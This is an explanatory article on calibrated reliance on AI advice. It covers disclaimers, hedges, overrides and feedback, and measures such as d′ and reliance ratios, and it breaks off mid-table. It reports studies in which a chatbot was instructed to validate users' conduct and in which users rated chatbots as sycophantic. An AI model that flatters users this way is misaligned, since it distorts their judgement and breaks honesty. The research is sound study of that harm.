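# Presenting AI advice as provisional and letting users override it: effects on calibrated reliance

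## The problem of trusting AI advice too much or too little

Calibrated reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is not. The advice may be a diagnosis, a forecast, an investment recommendation or a chatbot's answer, and a person makes the final decision. Some designers try to help that person by marking the advice as provisional, letting them change or reject it, or showing afterwards how the decision turned out.

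AI advice can sway people whether it is good or bad. In an online experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds. One fund strictly dominated the other, so it was the right choice regardless of a participant's taste for risk. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when an AI chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, though less effectively. In one version, the researchers presented the chatbot as a "bank AI" and told participants that the bank could profit from their choice. That disclosure did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026), where Guhling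 works.

Participants could go wrong by accepting the bad recommendation or by ignoring the good one. The problem had a correct answer, and bad advice led nearly three in ten participants away from it. The two percentages do not show that participants found good and bad advice equally convincing, because those who would have picked the better fund anyway had no room to improve.

### Reliance, trust and algorithm aversion

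Reliance is acting on the AI's advice, while trust is an attitude towards the AI. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the People + AI Guidebook that Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team wrote for product designers, defines trust as "the willingness to take a risk based on the expectation of a benefit". A person can trust an AI and never act on its advice, or rely on it without much trust.

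Suppose a doctor looks at a scan and sees a harmless cyst, but the software labels it a tumour. If the software is right and she keeps her own reading, she has under-relied, which means rejecting advice that would have improved her answer. If the software is wrong and she accepts its label, she has over-relied, which means following advice that is wrong or worse than her own answer. Calibrated reliance, which many papers call "appropriate reliance", would mean accepting the advice in the first case and rejecting it in the second, but she has to decide without knowing which case she is in.

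Calling a decision over-reliance or under-reliance does not assign blame. A doctor who follows wrong advice from a system with an excellent record has over-relied on it, even if nobody could fault her reasoning. A single case is therefore weak evidence of how well a person judges AI advice, so researchers look at how people handle many pieces of advice, some good and some bad.

Algorithm aversion is avoiding an algorithm that outperforms people, especially after seeing it err. The marketing researcher Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues popularised the term, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ explains. Other writers use it more loosely, including Musso, who applies it in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* to any preference for human advisers over AI ones. That would include a sensible preference for a human who is better than the AI. Researchers disagree about how common the aversion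 is. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, note that recent work has challenged the idea that people hesitate by default to use a machine's decisions.

### The usual experiment

Most laboratory studies of reliance use the Judge Advisor System, a design from older research on advice between people. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, by Baines, Dalal and colleagues, discusses that research alongside newer work on AI advisers. The participant, who plays the judge, answers a question alone, then sees the advice and answers again. The second answer is the one that counts, often for money.

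Researchers ask for a first answer before showing the advice because a participant who ends up with the same diagnosis as the AI may have held it already. Comparing the first and final answers shows whether the advice moved the person and how far. If someone guesses that a flat rents for £1,000 a month, sees an AI estimate of £1,400 and settles on £1,200, they have moved halfway to the AI's estimate. Researchers call that fraction the weight of advice, where 0 means the person kept their first answer and 1 means they adopted the AI's. When the answers are categories, such as cyst or tumour, researchers count how often people switch.

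The experimenter also knows the correct answers, so they can make some of the advice wrong on purpose, and they can randomly assign participants to see a warning, an explanation or a particular label. Roberts, in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, used the design with 384 people making investment decisions. Roberts varied whether the advice had a human or an AI label, how high the stakes were, and whether participants decided for themselves or for someone else.

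The design makes people form a view before they see the advice, which makes the experiment more controlled but less realistic. Participants always have a view to compare the advice with, while someone who opens a chatbot at work may never have formed one.

### When attitude and behaviour come apart

Two investment experiments at City, University of London (now City St George's), suggest that a questionnaire about trust cannot replace measuring how much people rely on advice. Musso and Kappes (2023) asked participants which kind of adviser they preferred, then had them play an investment game for real incentives with advice from either an AI or a human. The first experiment had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds. Musso reports that across both experiments, participants relied on AI and human advice to a similar degree, even if they preferred a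 human adviser.

That is evidence about a preference between advisers, which is narrower than trust, because a participant may prefer a human and still think the AI competent. Even when participants take advice from both equally, comparing the sources doesn't show whether they followed sound recommendations more readily than poor ones.

People can also view AI advice favourably without visibly relying on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking with a chatbot, talking with another person, or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Average donations did not differ between the groups, although this could hide opposite effects on different people. A donation also has no correct amount, so the experiment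 cannot show whether participants should have followed the advice.

Attitudes can still matter. Roberts's participants favoured advice labelled as human, though a subgroup analysis found this preference only when the advice was to invest a smaller amount. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those with more positive attitudes towards AI did worse when they received AI guidance, but not when they received human guidance. Trust affects reliance in some cases but not others, so a study that reports only trust has not measured reliance.

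### Where the aim comes from

The idea that people should match their reliance on a system to what it can do is older than chatbots. A standard reference is Lee and See's 2004 work on trust in automation. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, cite it for the point that users may rely on a system inappropriately when they trust it more than its capability warrants. On this view, more trust helps users who underrate the system and harms those who overrate it.

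Design guidance has the same aim. Google PAIR tells designers that users should not trust an AI product completely, but should know when to trust its predictions and when to apply their own judgement. Its example is an app that identifies plants from photographs. A hiker has to learn how well the app separates safe plants from unsafe ones, and whether it works as well in other seasons and in poor light. If most of the training examples came from North America, a user in South America has reason to be more careful, and PAIR suggests telling users this when they first open the app.

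The same chapter also calls explanations critical for building trust, and much of its practical advice is about establishing trust, increasing it and regaining it after an error. Companies can reasonably want this, but building trust is a different goal from calibrating it, and a feature can serve one without the other.

### Three design features and the case for each

A system can mark advice as provisional with a disclaimer, which is a notice on every answer that the AI may be wrong, or with a hedge, which is wording such as "I'm not sure, but" that marks a particular answer as uncertain. It can also present its explanation as something for the user to question. The reasoning is that people who expect errors will check before they act. Google PAIR accepts that a warning may lower trust in the prediction it accompanies, but says users may rely on the product more in the long run because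 they are less likely to over-trust it and be disappointed.

How much a warning can help depends on its content. Google PAIR illustrates this with two screens from an imaginary running app. In the recommended version, the app warns that it is after 6pm and that its route recommendations do not include street light data. In the version PAIR advises against, the app just tells the runner to be careful on the evening run. A runner who sees the first message knows to check the lighting, so she can accept a route along a lit road and reject one through a dark park. The second message makes her slightly uneasy about every route without helping her choose between them.

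An override is a user's decision to change or reject the AI's recommendation. One argument for allowing overrides is that users may know something the system does not. A version of this argument comes from a study covered in Portfolio Adviser's *AI investment advice could reduce returns by £42k*. Most of the AI tools in the study were too cautious and gave up long-term growth for little extra protection, while human advisers tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients. The researchers favoured having the AI write a first draft that a qualified professional can challenge or override. Each could in principle correct the other's mistakes, but only if the professional changes the draft where it is too cautious and leaves it alone where a change would reflect her own preferences.

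The other argument for overrides is that they give users more control. Schaap and colleagues describe handing a decision to an algorithm as giving up control in exchange for a better outcome, and say people weigh one against the other. An override gives some of that control back, which might make people more willing to use the system. But a user could be content with a system and still reject recommendations they should accept.

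Outcome feedback is information people get after a decision about which answer was right or what resulted. It is meant to let them learn where the AI is strong and where it is weak. Google PAIR notes that people learn faster when they see a response to their actions right away, because they can connect cause and effect more easily. To learn about advice, a user has to see the result, connect it with what the AI recommended, notice a pattern in the failures and remember that pattern when a similar case comes up. In many jobs, users don't see the result. For example, a bank that rejects a loan applicant on the AI's advice never finds out whether he would have repaid the loan. Feedback can also backfire if seeing one mistake makes people reluctant to rely on a system that still outperforms them.

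### Telling good advice from bad

The central question for each of these features is whether it improves discrimination or causes a blanket shift. Discrimination is the user's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A blanket shift is a change in how often people follow advice, by about the same amount whether the advice is good or bad. The two are easy to confuse because a blanket shift always improves some outcome. Suppose the doctor and the software disagree in 100 cases, and the software is right in 80 of them and the doctor in 20. These figures and those below are invented for illustration.

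| What the doctor does | Good advice refused | Bad advice followed | Wrong final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 70% of all advice | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Blanket fall: follows 50% of all advice | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Blanket rise: follows 90% of all advice | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Better discrimination: follows 75% of good advice, 40% of bad | 20 | 8 | 28 |

A warning that made the doctor less likely to follow any advice, good or bad, would reduce over-reliance from 14 cases to 10, and would look like a success in a study that counted only those cases. But her final diagnoses would be worse, because she would also reject 16 more pieces of good advice. If she instead became better at telling good advice from bad, both kinds of error would fall, although she would follow almost as much advice as before (68 cases instead of 70).

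Final accuracy is not enough to judge reliance either, because it also depends on how often the software is right. The blanket rise leaves the fewest wrong diagnoses in the table, but only because the software was usually right. If the software were right in 20 of the disagreements and the doctor in 80, the same rise from 70% to 90% in how often she follows it would increase her errors from 62 to 74, while the better discrimination of the last row would cut them to 37. A user who can tell good advice from bad has some protection if the system gets worse or is used on cases unlike those it handles well, whereas a user who has only learnt to follow more advice has none.

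## How calibrated reliance is measured

To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers look at cases where the advice differs from the person's own first answer. If a doctor and her software both identify a cyst, her final diagnosis would be the same whether she relied on the software or ignored it.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built their measurement method on this point. As in the Judge Advisor System, participants answer before and after seeing the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The researchers drop the four in which the first answer and the advice are the same. If participants keep their answer in these cases, the researchers can't tell whether they relied on themselves or the AI, and if they change it, they relied on neither.

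Many earlier studies included cases where people had already reached the AI's answer on their own, and measured how often their final answer matched the AI's when it was right. This can be very misleading. Suppose an AI is right about 100 scans, and a doctor had already reached the same diagnosis on 80 of them. If she accepts its advice on only 5 of the other 20, she agrees with 85% of its correct advice but follows only 25% of the correct advice that could have helped her.

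Leaving out cases where people and the AI agree also leaves less data. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, and found that people and the AI disagreed in only about a third of cases. Experimenters often compensate by showing more wrong advice than the system would normally give. Schemmer and colleagues used a system that identified fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants' final accuracy in such an experiment does not predict how accurate they would be with the same system at work.

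### The four results and the formulas

Each disagreement has one of four results. In this table, advice is helpful if following it would improve the user's answer and harmful if it would not.

| | User follows the advice | User keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is helpful | Rightly followed | Wrongly refused (under-reliance) |
| Advice is harmful | Wrongly followed (over-reliance) | Rightly refused |

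Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, adapted the method to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They calculated three figures from the four counts:

- Rate of following helpful advice = rightly followed ÷ (rightly followed + wrongly refused)
- Rate of refusing harmful advice = rightly refused ÷ (rightly refused + wrongly followed)
- Appropriate reliance ratio = rate of following helpful advice ÷ rate of following harmful advice

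The rate of following harmful advice is 1 minus the rate of refusing it. A ratio of 1 means that the user follows helpful and harmful advice equally often, and so does not distinguish between them. A ratio above 1 means that the user follows helpful advice more often. Schemmer and colleagues reported the first two rates as a pair instead of combining them into a ratio.

The two teams differ on how to treat cases where the user and the AI give different answers and both are wrong. This could not happen in the hotel review experiment, where every review was either genuine or fake, but it can happen in a multiple-choice test with five options. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases where exactly one side is right. Bo and colleagues class advice as harmful if it is no better than the user's first answer, reasoning that the user would at least learn something by working on the problem. They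 therefore count a switch from one wrong option to another as over-reliance, although it does not lower accuracy. Rates from studies that use different rules are not directly comparable.

### When the advice is a number

For numerical estimates, researchers calculate the weight of advice as follows:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

For the rent estimate described earlier, the weight is (1,200 − 1,000) ÷ (1,400 − 1,000), or 0.5. The formula becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is then very small. One of Bo and colleagues' participants, estimating the number of beans in a jar, started at 600, saw advice of 544 and finished at 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers discarded such extreme values and treated advice within about 10% of the first estimate as agreement.

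Researchers who sort numerical answers into the four results have to decide how far a person must move towards the advice to count as having followed it. Bo and colleagues tried three cut-offs. Participants were counted as relying on the advice in 79.7% of trials with a cut-off of 0.01, which included almost any movement towards it, 60.7% with a cut-off of 0.5, and 32.7% with a cut-off of 0.99, which required them to adopt the advice almost completely.

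The choice of cut-off affects more than the overall rate. For the same answers from participants who saw ordinary advice, with no warning or other change, the rate of refusing harmful advice was 0.15 at the lowest cut-off and 0.68 at the highest, and the appropriate reliance ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.45. Reporting only one cut-off can therefore make a group look gullible or cautious. If a design feature made people move 60% of the way toward the advice instead of 100%, reliance would appear to fall sharply at a cut-off of 0.99 but not change at 0.5.

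### A ratio that rises when nothing improves

The appropriate reliance ratio has another weakness that matters a great deal for judging warnings. In an invented example, a user and an AI disagree in 100 cases. Only the AI is right in 50 of them, and only the user is right in the other 50. The designers then add a warning to the advice, and the user faces 100 similar disagreements.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
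|---|---|---|
| Helpful advice followed, out of 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Harmful advice followed, out of 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Rate of following helpful advice | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rate of refusing harmful advice | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Before the warning, the user makes 40 correct decisions by following the AI and 20 by refusing it. Afterwards, the user makes 20 by following and 40 by refusing. The warning has reduced the rate of following by 40 percentage points for helpful and harmful advice alike. Yet the ratio of the rate of following helpful advice to the rate of following harmful advice rises from 1.33 to 2.0, as if the user had become better at judging advice.

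The ratio rises because the user already followed harmful advice less often, so the same fall of 40 points cuts that rate to a third but only halves the rate for helpful advice. A user who rejects nearly everything can score even higher. Following only 5 pieces of helpful advice and 2 of harmful advice would give a ratio of 2.5, but only 53 correct decisions. A ratio above 1 shows that a user has some ability to tell helpful advice from harmful advice, but a rise in the ratio does not show that this ability has grown. Bo and colleagues' evidence that a disclaimer improved reliance was a rise in this ratio.

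### Separating discrimination from caution

The last row of the table gives d′ ("dee-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. Applied to advice, the theory assumes that the user finds each recommendation more or less convincing. Helpful advice is more convincing on average, but some unhelpful advice is more convincing than some helpful advice. The user follows any recommendation that is convincing enough to pass a threshold, called the criterion.

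If the scores for helpful and harmful advice each form a bell curve of the same width, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It can be calculated from two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the hit rate, the rate of following helpful advice, and F is the false-alarm rate, the rate of following harmful advice. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. 80% of the area under the curve lies below 0.84, so z(0.8) is 0.84. Before the warning, d′ is z(0.8) − z(0.6), or 0.84 − 0.25. Afterwards it is z(0.4) − z(0.2), or −0.25 + 0.84. Both come to 0.59. The user is still just as good at telling helpful from harmful advice, but now has to be more convinced before following it. A user who could not tell them apart would have a d′ of 0, however often they followed advice.

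In their ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that when advice contradicted people's first judgement, they adopted it only 34% of the time if it was correct and refused it 80% of the time if it was incorrect. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a ratio of 1.7 and a d′ of about 0.43. People mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI recommended, so the 80% alone could make them seem better at catching its mistakes than they were. The researchers concluded that people had two separate problems, discriminating too poorly between correct and incorrect advice and following advice too seldom overall.

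Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed that a design can move the criterion without visibly changing accuracy. They asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, while others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but participants who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present. A hit meant spotting a real theme, so d′ measured skill at detecting themes instead of skill at judging advice. With only 20 word sets per person, the study could have missed a small difference in d′.

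A design change can also make people rely more on advice whether or not it is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of incorrect advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The study's overall score for appropriate reliance rose. However, the researchers tested whether the explanations affected correct and incorrect advice differently and found no measurable difference. They warned against reading the higher score as evidence that participants had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Studies of any design feature need this test, because a significant change for correct advice and a non-significant one for incorrect advice do not by themselves show that the two changes differ.

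d′ has limits of its own. If a user refuses every piece of harmful advice, the false-alarm rate is 0 and the formula gives infinity. This happens often when each person sees only a few cases. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends a standard correction that adds one half to the count and one to the total. Someone who followed none of 10 harmful recommendations would then have a false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.05. The paper also recommends estimating d′ from several test items together.

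d′ also doesn't show how cautious a user should be, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the worked example, the warning prevents 20 cases of over-reliance and causes 20 of under-reliance. If following bad advice leads to needless surgery while refusing good advice only means repeating a scan, the warning leaves the user better off by making them more cautious, even though they get no better at judging the advice.

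### Following too often or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure both problems on a single scale, by how much they worsen the user's results. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to succeed.

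The framework uses four scores:

1. The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer.
2. The benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker.
3. The constrained benchmark is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
4. The last is the score that the real person achieved.

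The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, or how much the score drops from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score, or how much the score drops from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources of answers.

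In the worked example, always following the AI gives 50 correct decisions out of 100, and so does never following it. Assume that an ideal decision-maker could tell which recommendations are helpful and get all 100 decisions right. Before the warning, the user follows 70 recommendations and gets 60 decisions right. The best possible choice of 70 would include all 50 helpful recommendations and 20 harmful ones, giving 80 correct decisions. The user therefore loses 20 decisions by following the AI too often and another 20 by following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by the possible gain of 50 gives 0.4.

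After the warning, the user follows 30 recommendations. At best, all 30 are helpful, and the user again makes 80 correct decisions because they miss the other 20 helpful ones. Both losses are still 0.4, but the user has gone from following 20 recommendations too many to following 20 too few.

Separating how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it on the right questions can change what researchers conclude from an experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study by Bansal and others in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations did not improve performance, and suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss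 came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed that, but information about which questions the AI tends to get wrong might have.

The hardest part is estimating the ideal score. When no two cases are alike, as with written questions, the data contain only one outcome per case, so an ideal decision-maker fitted to those data is effectively given the answers. This sets the benchmark too high and can exaggerate the discrimination loss, since some of the AI's errors may be impossible for anyone to spot. Guo and colleagues used this upper estimate for their main results, then grouped similar cases to get a more cautious estimate, and report that their conclusions held.

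### Why override and agreement rates are not enough

Companies can easily count how often employees override an AI system or agree with it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that these counts reveal little about whether the resulting decisions are right. Suppose an AI is right in 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions, and the user accepts 7 of its recommendations. If those are the 7 correct ones, the user gets every decision right. If the user accepts all 3 wrong recommendations and overrides 3 correct ones, only 4 decisions are right. The agreement rate is 70% and the override rate 30% in both cases. Accuracy alone is also ambiguous, because with this AI a final accuracy of 70% is compatible with agreement rates from 40% to 100%.

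Counting only disagreements helps, but it isn't enough. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) report a switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer. In the worked example, it falls from 70% to 30%. Judging whether 30% is too low requires knowing how often the AI is right when the two disagree, and judging whether the user can tell good recommendations from bad ones requires knowing which they followed. The switch rate provides neither, so Srinivasan and Thomason also report over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

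Researchers do not always report both errors. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Of these, 13 reported a figure for over-reliance, but only 8 reported one for under-reliance. Reporting only over-reliance would make the warning in the worked example look like a clear success.

Workplace data also usually lack a first answer because, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, people often see the AI's recommendation from the start. Researchers can ask for a first answer, but this may change the behaviour they want to measure, since people can become attached to what they have written down. Bo and colleagues likewise note that answering first is a way of making people think harder about the advice. Even with a first answer, researchers cannot fill in the four results if nobody learns which answer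 was right, or if the decision has no right answer.

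## Telling users that an answer may be wrong

A disclaimer, such as the small print on a chatbot's screen, is the least specific way to mark AI advice as provisional, because it doesn't indicate which answers to doubt. It can help users tell good advice from bad only indirectly, by getting them to read the advice more critically or check it elsewhere. A hedge or a low confidence score applies to a single answer and could help users spot bad advice directly, if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

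### Disclaimers

Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer in an online experiment with 400 people in the United States. Each participant answered two hard logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated how many beans were in two glass jars. They gave answers before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The advice on the reasoning questions was wrong about half the time.

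The control group saw ordinary advice, which named an answer and defended it in a few sentences. The disclaimer group saw the same advice with a reminder that the AI might not know everything about their problem and that they should verify what it said. For another group, the researchers highlighted in red the words the model had given a low probability. The remaining participants had to work out the answer themselves, because their advice either argued for an option without naming it or set out the bean calculation without the final figure.

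The table gives the results for the reasoning questions. The last column applies the d′ formula to the two rates.

| Version of the advice | Rate of following helpful advice | Rate of refusing harmful advice | Appropriate reliance ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
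| Answer left implicit | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 0.53 |

Over-reliance was lower in all three groups that saw altered advice. With highlighting or an implicit answer, participants also followed less of the helpful advice, though these decreases could be due to chance, and the ratio did not improve significantly. By contrast, participants who saw the disclaimer refused more of the harmful advice and followed slightly more of the helpful advice. A general shift toward or away from following advice cannot explain both changes.

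The evidence for this benefit is thin. Each group supplied only about 170 disagreements with the AI. If the disclaimer did nothing, a difference in the ratio at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time (p = .04). The researchers made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for the number, and this was the weakest of the eight they counted as significant. Correcting only for the three comparisons of the ratio on the reasoning questions would have made it non-significant. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants spent about as long on advice with a disclaimer as on ordinary advice, so there is no sign that the disclaimer made them read more carefully.

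On the bean task, the disclaimer seems to have made people more cautious about the advice but no better at telling helpful advice from harmful advice. The rate of moving more than halfway towards the advice fell from 0.80 to 0.74 when the advice was helpful and from 0.61 to 0.53 when it was harmful, so d′ was almost the same without the disclaimer (0.56) as with it (0.57). Neither fall was significant with this halfway cut-off, but participants who saw the disclaimer did move less far towards the advice overall.

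Leaving out the final figure had a bigger effect and a bigger drawback. If any real movement towards the advice counts as reliance, participants refused harmful advice 43% of the time instead of 15%, but they followed helpful advice 67% of the time instead of 91%. They also spent much longer on the advice. Bo and colleagues suggest that some participants didn't think the arithmetic was worth the effort, which would lead them to ignore good and bad advice alike.

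Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after seeing the advice. On the reasoning questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or refused the AI than when they had made the right choice. The disclaimer group was the only one in which people who followed the AI gained significantly less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. This also favours the disclaimer, but it too rests on an uncorrected p-value of .04.

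### Warnings that name the fault

A warning that is the same on every answer can still tell users what kind of fault to expect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no warning, and others saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI. Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that such flattery had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

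The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. Both stronger banners made participants trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But these banners did not make participants significantly less convinced that they had been in the right, or significantly more willing to apologise or make amends.

The contrast between opinion and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The stronger banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. They lowered participants' belief that they were in the right by a similar amount, 0.08 or 0.09, but this was not significant. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, but the margin of error for the second effect extends to about 0.2, so a small but useful effect is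 still possible and a large one is unlikely.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested warnings that were harder to miss. They asked 669 people to write a paragraph giving their opinion on a political question, edit an AI-written version until it reflected their view, and then choose between the two. Some had to click through a pop-up before editing and again before choosing. Some groups saw a warning about changes that earlier participants had disliked, such as making a political opinion seem more extreme. Others saw a message about changes that earlier participants had welcomed, such as clearer writing, and others saw both.

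Without a pop-up, writers edited the AI's paragraph 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 58% of the time. None of the pop-ups changed either figure significantly. The writers may have ignored the warning, but they may also have noticed the distortion and accepted it in return for clearer prose, or been unable to see it. In the team's main experiment, AI help made writers seem 4 to 5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, which would be hard to spot in a single paragraph even for a writer who knows that AI tends to exaggerate.

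Neither experiment can show whether a warning helps people tell good advice from bad. All of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants talked to a flattering chatbot, so nobody could have rejected sound advice because of the banner. The other experiment concerned paragraphs of political opinion, which have no correct version. Both experiments do show that people can read a warning, and even think less of the AI because of it, without acting very differently.

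### Getting used to the warning

A disclaimer that works on the first day may stop working after a month. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility, comparing it to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. Their participants saw the disclaimer four times and typically finished the experiment in about ten minutes, so the experiment didn't test how the disclaimer affects someone who sees it every day.

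There is good reason to expect users to learn to ignore disclaimers. If an AI is right 95% of the time and every answer carries a disclaimer, 19 out of 20 disclaimers appear beside a correct answer. Users who check will usually find nothing wrong, and they will find errors less often as the AI improves. Ignoring the disclaimer is then reasonable, even though the remaining errors may be serious.

Bo and colleagues suspect that disclaimers work best for new or occasional users, such as students who only sometimes consult a tutoring chatbot. They suggest varying how the warning appears in a conversation, or showing it only when errors are especially likely. Varying the warning might keep people's attention for longer, but they still wouldn't know which answers to doubt. A warning shown only when errors are likely would be a hedge, because it would mark those answers.

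### Hedges placed at random

The best-known experiment on hedges dates from 2023, when chatbots were much less accurate than they are now. In it, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. Everyone could look things up. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but".

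The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, which let them measure the effect of the wording on its own. It also meant that a hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong.

| | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
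| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and significantly increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same directions, but these could be due to chance. Participants who never saw the AI's answers were at least as accurate as any group that saw them, because half of those answers were wrong.

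The rise in accuracy of almost 9 points suggests that people in the first-person group became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AI was right half the time, so if they had just rejected right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, their accuracy would not have changed. It is puzzling that random hedges could improve people's judgment, but the results for individual answers help to explain it. Within that group, people told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with and without a hedge. When the AI was right, participants answered correctly 92.2% of the time without a hedge and 89.2% with one. When it was wrong, the figures were 43.6% and 52.0%. If agreeing with the AI counts as following its advice, the discrimination score (d′) is 1.26 for unhedged answers and 1.29 for hedged ones, compared with about 0.76 for people who never saw a hedge.

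The improvement therefore extended to answers without a hedge. Seeing the AI express uncertainty on some questions plausibly made people more careful on all of them, as a good disclaimer is supposed to do. This interpretation depends on an exploratory analysis. Kim and colleagues also did not collect people's answers before showing them the AI's, so "agreement" includes people who would have given the same answer anyway.

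The impersonal hedges acted more like a general warning, with participants rejecting more of both the right and the wrong answers. Participants agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, but their accuracy was almost the same for both (69.4% and 70.3%).

Some participants also took the absence of a hedge as a sign that the answer was probably right. One wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." That rule is sensible if the AI hedges more often when it is wrong, but in this experiment it did not, which made the rule risky.

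### Hedges placed on actual errors

A stronger test of hedging puts the hedges where the mistakes are. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026, Microsoft Research and Harvard University) did this with recordings of a puzzle task. In the original sessions, a person could see a target pattern of four pieces and told an AI which pieces to place. The AI chose from 24 similar-looking pieces that the person could not see. If the person asked for the pink spiral piece and there were two, the AI might pick the wrong one and reply only that it had placed the piece.

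The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who took the role of the person giving instructions. For each move, participants estimated how likely the AI was to have chosen the right piece. They also said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had chosen correctly in only about 36% of the moves, but its messages gave little sign of this.

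Each participant saw one of five versions. The moves were identical across versions, and only the information about them changed:

- The default version showed the AI's original message.
- The described version added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed.
- The accurately hedged version added the description and also put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones.
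- The self-hedged version added the description and put hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was high.
- The visible version showed the original message and the board itself.

| Version | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 |
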